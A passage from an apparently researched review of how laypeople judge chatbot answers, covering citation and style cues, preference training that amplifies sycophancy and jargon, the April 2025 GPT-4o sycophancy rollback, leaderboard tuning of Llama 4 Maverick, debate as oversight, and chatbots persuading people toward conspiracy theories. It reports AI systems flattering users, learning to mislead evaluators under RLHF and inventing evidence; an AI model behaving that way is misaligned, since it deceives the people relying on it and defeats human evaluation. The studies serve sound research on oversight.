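Physicians were also less likely to resist the system's mistakes when they saw the same cue. In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and the system had a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did. They judged the sources themselves, so those who were less sure of their answer may also have been readier to see support for the system's. The experiment therefore does not prove that the citations caused physicians to abandon their answers, but it shows that expertise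 in the field did not reliably protect them from the system's mistakes.

Even medically trained readers find long answers hard to check. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers look for errors in 541 chatbot answers, mainly about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical experts then reviewed 834 passages, nearly all of them either disputed among the first readers or flagged by GPT-5. When the experts found an error, the first readers had marked it only about one time in six. Many of the errors were small and surrounded by correct information.

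When two of the experts reviewed the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time. This is barely more than the roughly 80% expected by chance, given that they judged about 89% of these passages to contain an error. In such borderline cases, a layperson who disagrees with one specialist is not necessarily wrong.

None of these studies tested the same specialists both inside and outside their field, so they do not fully settle whether specialists resist the cues only within it. The academics in Oliveira and colleagues' study relied on surface cues outside their field, but presentation or citations still influenced the physicians and clinicians in subjects they knew. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between programmers' familiarity with a topic and whether they missed an error in it, but with only twelve programmers they could easily have failed to detect such a link.

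### When the preferred answer was also the better one

Preferring AI answers does laypeople no harm when those answers are better. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, chatbots' answers about weight-loss surgery were more accurate and complete than those of a group of experts, and less often misleading. The researchers deliberately chose general questions that they expected chatbots to answer well. On these questions, a patient who preferred the chatbots' answers would usually have been right, even judging only by style.

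Ayers and colleagues found that expert evaluators rated ChatGPT's replies to patients on a public forum as better and more empathetic than physicians' replies. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* describes a repeat with a large online sample of laypeople, who also rated the chatbot's replies higher and trusted them more. The chatbot's replies contained more validation and praise than the physicians', but also more medical information, so the participants may have been responding to flattery, useful content or both.

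Patients do not always favour AI. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated replies from a chatbot and from physicians to messages from people with cancer. The panel found the two about equally trustworthy when the messages asked for general information, but when they concerned medical decisions, it gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to 49% of the chatbot's replies and 7% of the physicians'.

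Choosing the better of two answers may also be easier than finding the errors in one. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%, yet they preferred the physician's answer in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 comparisons respectively. The beginner may have known more than an ordinary patient, but the result suggests that someone who misses many mistakes can still recognise the better adviser when one is much better than the other.

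## What happens to the cues when systems are trained on approval

In the studies described so far, laypeople judged finished systems. Developers also use such judgments to train the next system, so a cue that sways readers now can later appear in nearly every answer. Readers may then keep relying on it even though it no longer helps them tell good systems from bad ones.

### From votes to habits

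In preference training, developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The model gives each answer a score, which is used in the Bradley–Terry formula as the logarithm of a system's strength is in a ranking. Scores therefore rise for whatever features the chosen answers tend to share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train many of the best open-source reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. If the answers were otherwise alike, scores that fit these figures would be 0.64 higher for the structured answer and 0.18 higher for the one with jargon.

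Next, developers train the chatbot to earn high scores, usually with a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the original model. If training fully succeeds at balancing the scores against this penalty, it multiplies the odds of one answer against another by:

e^(difference in score ÷ β)

Suppose a chatbot uses jargon in 20% of its answers, and jargon adds 0.18 to an answer's score. Training raises that share to 23% with a strong penalty (β = 1) and to about 60% with a weak one (β = 0.1). A preference that is barely visible in the votes can therefore have a large effect on the chatbot's answers. The same process strengthens accuracy, but only when voters recognise and reward it.

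Real training is more complicated than this calculation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that when a model becomes more sycophantic after preference training, it is often unclear whether the reward model, the optimisation method or both caused the change.

### Why a common cue is less informative

Bayes' rule shows what happens to a reader who relies on such a cue. Suppose that half of all advisers are reliable, and that 80% of the reliable ones and 40% of the unreliable ones sound polished. The chance that a polished adviser is reliable is then:

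(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 67%

Now suppose that developers train every system to sound polished, and the shares rise to 95% and 90%:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 51%

Goldman's likelihood ratio for polish has fallen from 2 to about 1.06. Someone who still gives polish its old weight will be 67% confident in a polished adviser when 51% is justified, and will make this mistake more often because more than nine in ten advisers are now polished.

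The change also affects choices between two advisers. Suppose one is reliable and the other is not, and a layperson picks the more polished one, tossing a coin if both or neither are polished. The layperson picks the reliable adviser 70% of the time with the original shares and 52.5% with the new ones, mostly because the two advisers now sound alike in 86% of pairs.

Training may also make systems more reliable, which would help readers even if the cue became useless. If 80% of advisers were reliable and a polished one had an 81% chance of being reliable, noticing polish would add only one percentage point to a reader's confidence. Training for a cue could also make systems less accurate. The likelihood ratio could then fall below 1, meaning that the more appealing adviser would be less likely to be reliable.

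### How reward models and AI judges differ from people

A reward model may also favor some features more strongly than the people whose choices it imitates. To test this, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. The model then rewrote the exaggerated answer to remove the feature, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three AI judges. AI judges are general-purpose models that developers use in place of people to compare answers. The three in this study were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

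The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. People slightly disliked the exaggerated features. Having more of one had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices.

Reward models favoured jargon and vagueness more than people did, by a wider margin than for the other cues, and made a different choice from people on more than half of the pairs testing those two cues. They chose structured answers and sycophantic answers about as often as people did, though they often chose the sycophantic answer on different questions. AI judges, however, chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced human raters with AI judges to save money might therefore reward flattery that people would not have rewarded.

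Each conversation had only one turn, so the figures may not apply to sycophancy that builds up over a long conversation. The answers were also artificial, and people may notice a feature more easily when researchers have exaggerated it.

Natural answers show a milder bias toward length. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, gathered 1.3 million human preferences between answers to questions that need a detailed explanation. They asked three AI judges to predict people's choices in a test sample and looked at the cases in which a judge got it wrong:

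| AI judge | Judge chose the longer answer, people the shorter | Judge chose the shorter answer, people the longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 232 | 199 |

When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer 59% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout did so 54% of the time. This does not prove that the judges are biased towards length, because an unbiased judge would also err this way more often if people had chosen the shorter answer more often overall. Many of the human preferences also came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, which may reflect jokes or popularity as well as quality.

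Jahan and colleagues also predicted people's preferences from nine automatically scored qualities. Coherence and completeness had the largest positive weights (0.59 and 0.41), while factuality had a weight of only 0.05. The scoring tools are imperfect and use different scales, so the weights are not a precise ranking. Still, such preferences would give a reward model much clearer evidence about whether an answer is coherent than about whether its claims are true.

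### Whether preference training makes errors more convincing

If reward models score answers partly on appearance, training might teach a chatbot to make its wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and asked people to check the models' output from before and after preference training.

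For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two options was correct. They could see the passage (about 5,000 tokens on average), the model's choice and its argument. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it. The experiment therefore measured whether evaluators believed a single answer, and time limited them more than lack of knowledge did.

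The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model fitted to the judgments of people who had evaluated arguments about these kinds of passages. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

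| Training | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three experiments. After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and evaluators approved wrong answers far less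 often.

These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit, and may explain much of the reported effect. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims.

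Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But the incentive alone does not show how much a competently trained chatbot misleads anyone, and the figures in the table are not a sound estimate of this. There is better evidence that reward models score some persuasive falsehoods above the truth. Claude 2's reward model, for example, did this with some answers that agreed with a user's misconception. How far the final chatbot exploits such mistakes depends on what else developers reward and how long they train it.

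### Training a model to be warm

Training for a cue can also make it misleading by changing what a system says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o and Llama models of two sizes. They took answers from real chatbot conversations and rewrote them with more empathy, informality and validation to sound warmer, while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained the models to imitate the rewritten answers. This is supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment shows what training for warmth can do, but it does not show that training on users' votes would have the same result.

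The original models answered 4% to 35% of questions incorrectly, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks.

The increase depended on what users revealed about themselves:

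| What the user's message added to the question | Extra errors by the warm model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

A sad user with a mistaken belief may be more likely than most to welcome a warm reply, and would also be more likely to get a wrong one.

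To check whether any retraining would have caused the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but this explained little of the increase in errors. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as before, except for the smallest, which did worse on general knowledge. A developer who ran only such tests could have missed the problem.

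The warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth. For example, the validating language in the warm answers could have trained the models to accept users' beliefs. That would still matter to laypeople, because companies that want a friendly chatbot may train it on similar material. But the results do not mean that the warmer of any two chatbots is less accurate, since a developer can train for both warmth and accuracy.

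### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of approval affecting a widely used system. The company finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

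OpenAI believes that the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings combined with other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI presented this explanation as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

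Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they chose and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. Managers released the update because users had responded well, a decision the company later called wrong.

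The company had used approval both to train the model and to test it. Such a test can show whether users like an answer, but if training has made the answers more likeable without making them better, the model will still score higher.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot lower than the default, which may seem to conflict with the user test. The results may differ because people like flattery in a single answer but tire of it later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Neither statement gives the size of the effect on users' ratings, so the update may also have been only slightly more popular than the previous version.

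### The Llama 4 Maverick that people could not download

The same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, but attributed it to an "experimental chat version". LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the downloadable version to its ranking.

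The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported that the experimental version of Maverick wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, and that the standard version ranked 32nd. The ranks show that a developer could tune a model to win far more votes, but not which version was more accurate. Someone who chose Maverick because of its score would have got the standard version, which voters liked much less. Style adjustment can correct for some of this tuning, but only for the features that a ranking site measures.

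*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, counted 27 private models that Meta tested there shortly before releasing Llama 4, compared with 10 from Google in the same period. Testing many versions can raise a published score even if none is better than the rest. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, just by chance. If the versions also differed in style, choosing the highest scorer would select the style that voters liked most, without any further training.

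Arena, formerly LMArena, rejected the audit's broader criticisms and defended the platform's integrity. It said it showed the best models more often, whichever company had made them, to improve the experience for users. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, had said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

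### Changes since 2025

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good. Its first statement had said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several default personalities. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that people tire of, but satisfaction is still a form of approval. A user who never discovers that an answer was wrong may remain satisfied with it.

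Arena's April 2026 policy addresses the problem with Maverick directly. A company that wants a public score for a model before its release must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical to the tested one. If it turns out to be different, Arena removes the score until it can test the released version. Companies may still test several variants anonymously and see the results in private, and Arena shares conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. When a company releases one of these variants, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes reduce the advantage of a lucky score, but a model chosen for its appealing style will keep the advantage that style gives it.

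Researchers have also tried to correct the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature, to teach the reward model not to score that feature highly. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, without a loss on a standard test of reward models. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. On sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and the extra training widened that gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* instead proposes changing the second stage of training so that the model stays as close as possible to the normally trained version without agreeing with users more than it did before.

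Measurements from 2026 suggest that chatbots still favour the user's side by default. Conlon and Schwardmann found this in their default chatbot, which was typical of the many other models they tested. But Naveed and Fain made a chatbot much better at resisting a mistaken user by changing its instructions, so developers could reduce some of this sycophancy without retraining their models.

Newer studies used different tests from the ones Sharma and colleagues ran in 2023, so it is hard to say how much chatbots have improved since then. Developers still have reasons to make their systems agreeable. Ibrahim and colleagues report that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to maintain a "warm relationship" with users.

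## Experiments on whether arguments and checking help novices find the truth

Goldman advised novices to look for dialectical superiority, and his critics doubted that this would help, but neither side had measurements. Computer scientists have since produced some because they face a similar problem. If AI systems come to know more than their supervisors, people will have to judge answers they cannot check. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

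### Judges who have not read the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The AI advisers had the full text, but the judges could not see the story, which made them novices.

In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one answer and responded to questions. It defended the wrong answer half the time, and the judge did not know when. The total word limit was the same in both conditions, so debate could not do better just by giving the judge more text.

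| What the judge had | Human judges right | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed advisers | 88% | 76% |

After a debate, judges could also tell better which of their answers were right. When they read debates without taking part, they were at least 75% confident on about 65% of the questions and got 94% of those right. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate.

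These judges were better prepared than most chatbot users. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their decisions well. Advisers could quote the story, and the judges had the unusual help of software that marked every quotation that matched the text. A judge therefore knew that those words were in the story without having read it, which makes a verified quotation exoteric in Goldman's terms. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a tool, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

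They also made the advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. With AI judges, this improved accuracy in debates because it helped the debater defending the right answer more than the opponent. It reduced accuracy when there was only one adviser and no opponent to rebut it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to more kinds of tasks, using only AI judges. Debate again beat a single adviser, but it beat letting the judge answer directly only on some tasks.

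### Human judges and newer systems

Later experiments tested people on questions about the real world, where they may already hold an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as research on mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser or as both debaters. Both studies recorded people's answers before and after they heard the arguments:

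| Subject | Advisers | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Two | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | One | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Two | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | One | 51.3% | 48.8% |

A single adviser lowered accuracy most among people who began with mainstream views on COVID-19, from 63.4% to 55.9%. Among similar people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1%.

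Part of the large gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment may be a return towards chance, because the judges who read a debate happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. These judges also finished far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no text to quote that the judges could trust, which may explain much of the difference, though the two experiments also used different judges and questions.

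Carro and colleagues found that combining people's separate verdicts was more accurate than relying on one person. The accuracy of the majority vote in small groups rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting groups discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further.

### Why an opponent helps

An adviser who defends a wrong answer can leave out the evidence against it. Suppose a judge who has not read a story has to decide why a character leaves town. One adviser argues that the character fears arrest and quotes a line about a policeman at the station. The story also contains a letter telling the character that his sister is ill. A judge who hears only this adviser would not know to ask about the letter, but an opposing adviser can quote it.

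The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues found that judges with a single adviser most often went wrong by failing to get the important quotations from an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. In debates, judges most often went wrong because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is much like a judge with a single adviser. But advisers in the experiments defend wrong answers half the time, and ordinary chatbots do not, so the experiments make a single adviser look worse than it usually is. If a chatbot answers 95% of a person's questions correctly, that person will do better by accepting every answer than by judging debates with 88% accuracy. An opposing adviser is most useful when the chatbot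 is often wrong or has been set up to mislead.

Asking two chatbots the same question also differs from holding a debate, because neither chatbot has seen the other's argument or looked for what it left out. Their answers may conflict, which at least warns the reader. A reader could ask each to criticise the other's answer, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may criticise less forcefully than a debater would.

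The judges may have succeeded by relying on the evidence itself, especially when software had verified it, rather than by noticing which side left points unanswered. The results are therefore clearer evidence for hearing both sides than for Goldman's test of dialectical superiority.

### A persuasive adviser with no opponent

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of one-sided arguments. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. They then discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. A fact-checking system classified 91% of the theories as false.

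The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief:

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
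|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Arguments for the truth had no consistent advantage in these averages, but they did produce more of the largest changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points away from belief, while only 7% of those who heard arguments for it moved that far towards belief.

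In the first two experiments, people also gave higher ratings to the chatbot that promoted the theory than to the one that argued against it. In the first, its arguments averaged 4.11 for strength on a five-point scale, compared with 3.84 for the other chatbot. On a ten-point scale for new information, the averages were 6.15 and 5.14. People also found the promoting chatbot more collaborative, perhaps because it argued for a theory they already half believed. They considered both chatbots about equally unbiased.

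The paper is inconsistent about the combined ratings from its experiments. Its abstract and discussion say that the chatbot promoting the theories was rated higher, but in a pooled analysis of conversations where the chatbots followed instructions, those arguing against the theories were rated slightly higher. It is safer to conclude that people rated the misleading version of GPT-4o more highly, which may not hold for every model.

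In about 15% of conversations, the chatbot told to be accurate did not argue for the theory as instructed, and it often ended up arguing against it once it began presenting facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard version. The share of its checkable claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%.

An AI system could mislead people with true statements, for example by stressing suspicious facts and leaving out their context. A layperson who checked each sentence might find nothing wrong and still reach a false conclusion. An opponent could supply the missing context, as in the debates about stories.

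The effect depended on the model as well as the instruction. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among people whose belief it was supposed to increase. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. People who talked to the other three models moved strongly towards the theories. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) likewise found that, on political issues, methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

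After the first experiment, people who had heard arguments for a theory talked to another chatbot that rebutted the false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. This resembles hearing an opponent, but the researchers also told people that the earlier chatbot had misled them, which a real opponent couldn't establish just by saying it.

### Whether arguments help true answers more than false ones

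In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what arguments add to a bare answer. In their study, 420 students answered 30 tricky questions, each with two possible answers, about subjects such as physics and probability. The students then got advice on five of the questions. Some talked to GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes, while others saw only a message from an AI assistant stating that a particular answer was correct.

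On the last question, the AI always defended the wrong answer. For each student, Jones and colleagues chose the correctly answered question the student had been most confident about, and this confidence averaged 95%. Even so, the AI's arguments made the wrong answer much more persuasive. Of the students who talked to the AI, 42% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw the bare message.

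But on earlier questions, arguments helped true answers more. These figures are for students who disagreed with the AI and had not learned whether its previous answers were right:

| Form of advice | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Accepted it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| Bare message | 25% | 32% |

People who accepted an answer after a conversation were thus responding to something that tended to accompany correct answers. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a single adviser's arguments can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it comes from an exploratory analysis and concerns questions on which students already had firm opinions.

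The advantage disappeared on questions that students knew little about. In an earlier experiment with 123 students, Jones and colleagues ended with a question that each student had been unsure about (average confidence was 21%). The AI persuaded students 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Arguments may help less when people, like novices, have little or no knowledge to test them against.

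Another experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and the researchers told both which answer to defend. On the last question, people accepted the human advisers' true answers 65% of the time and their false answers 33% of the time. They accepted GPT-5's true answers 78% of the time and its false answers 63% of the time, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. The human advisers were least persuasive when they defended a false answer they had rejected, succeeding only 26% of the time. People may argue badly for something they think is wrong, which gives listeners a clue that a fluent AI system may not provide. This is only a possibility, because the difference between the two kinds of adviser was not statistically significant.

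### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

People did learn to resist a misleading AI adviser when they found out that it had been wrong, much as they did with overconfident human advisers. In the experiment with 420 students, the AI was right on all of the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. Half learned the correct answer each time. On the last question, where the AI was wrong for everyone, this is how many followed it:

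| Form of advice and feedback | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, four conversations full of wrong arguments did not make students more cautious. The difference was 10 points toward less caution, which could be chance. Feedback also harmed students whose adviser had been right, because they trusted the adviser on the one question where it misled them.

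People's trust in the AI mostly started high and fell after errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and rise as the AI proved reliable. Even with feedback, people sometimes relied on the AI for questions they were unsure about. In the earlier experiment with 123 students, those who had seen the AI make four mistakes in a row still adopted its next answer 61% of the time.

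### Fewer people saying "I don't know"

People check an answer only if they doubt that they know it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that access to AI can remove this doubt. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that chatbots were likely to get wrong, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did.

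In one experiment, 843 people either had no AI or could ask for its answer. Some also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining:

| AI advice | Money at stake | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | No | 32% | 28% |
| Available | No | 2% | 11% |
| Unavailable | Yes | 41% | 27% |
| Available | Yes | 8% | 16% |

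At these stakes, a person should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. Based on the averages in the table, people without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, while people with AI would lose about 36 cents. The second group would lose more partly because they answered more often and partly because the AI persuaded some of them to abandon correct answers.

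The risk of losing money helped a little. People asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3 and declined to answer more often, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. The pattern was nearly the same in an experiment where the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search pages. Without money at stake, only 1% of answers were "I don't know" or similar, compared with 35% when there was no AI.

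People also felt surer of their wrong answers when they used AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake. Declining to answer less often would have been sensible if the AI had usually been right, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an accurate one. Their experiments show that people seldom declined to answer when the AI was unreliable, even though they could have done so without penalty.

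### Warnings, buttons and other sources

Designers can make checking easier, but people still have to do it. In the experiment by Liao and Sundar that McVerry describes, some participants saw a small icon warning that the health assistant's information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them had to click it before continuing, while others could ignore it. The remaining participants had neither the icon nor the button.

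The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of the participants checked the information when they had the option. Those who clicked may have been more doubtful from the start, so comparing them with the others may exaggerate the effect of checking. The button also gave them a direct answer about the evidence, which people outside an experiment usually have to find and judge for themselves.

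In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six factual questions with four possible answers each, along with answers from a chatbot that was right half the time. Participants could check these answers however they liked, including by questioning the chatbot further, searching the web or using other AI systems. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

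Some participants saw a neutral chatbot and others saw a warm one that gave the same answers but added emojis, emotional words and the greeting "Amazing question!". When the answer was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, after the researchers accounted for other differences. Warmth did not significantly change how often participants got the right answer or whether they checked. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided what to trust, and four of them saw it as a reason for doubt.

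Whether people checked depended mostly on their habits. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and tended to question the same chatbot again. Their trust helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants had already settled on the chatbot's answer and treated one page that agreed with it as enough. Consulting other AI sources did predict accuracy overall, but the details make this less encouraging:

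- When the chatbot was right, people who used more AI sources were significantly more likely to answer correctly.
- When it was wrong, the link was weak and not statistically significant.
- People who generally used more AI sources did better, but the same person did no better on the questions where they used more of them.

So consulting other AI systems may have done more to reassure people about right answers than to expose wrong ones. The people who consulted these systems may also have been better at such questions for other reasons. The study does not show that asking a second chatbot makes people more accurate.

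### When a second chatbot adds little

A second chatbot's agreement is weak evidence if it would probably have agreed even when the first was wrong, as Goldman argued about experts. But if two chatbots each answer 80% of two-choice questions correctly and their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree.

Now suppose that when the first chatbot is wrong, the second makes the same mistake 75% of the time. Each is still right on 80% of questions, but the second now contradicts only a quarter of the first one's errors, and when they agree they are right 83% of the time. Someone who treats the two as independent will be far too confident in their agreement.

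The questions that Yazan and colleagues wrote show how such errors can arise. One was about which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many web pages wrongly call it the first. Two chatbots from different companies may search the web separately and both repeat this mistake. In the tax example, three chatbots agreed on a wrong figure because they had all missed the same new deduction.

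More capable systems can also fail on the same question. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three were often right on the other questions but failed on the hardest, which asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. A user who asked all three would at least have been warned if their wrong answers differed, but would have been falsely reassured if they matched.

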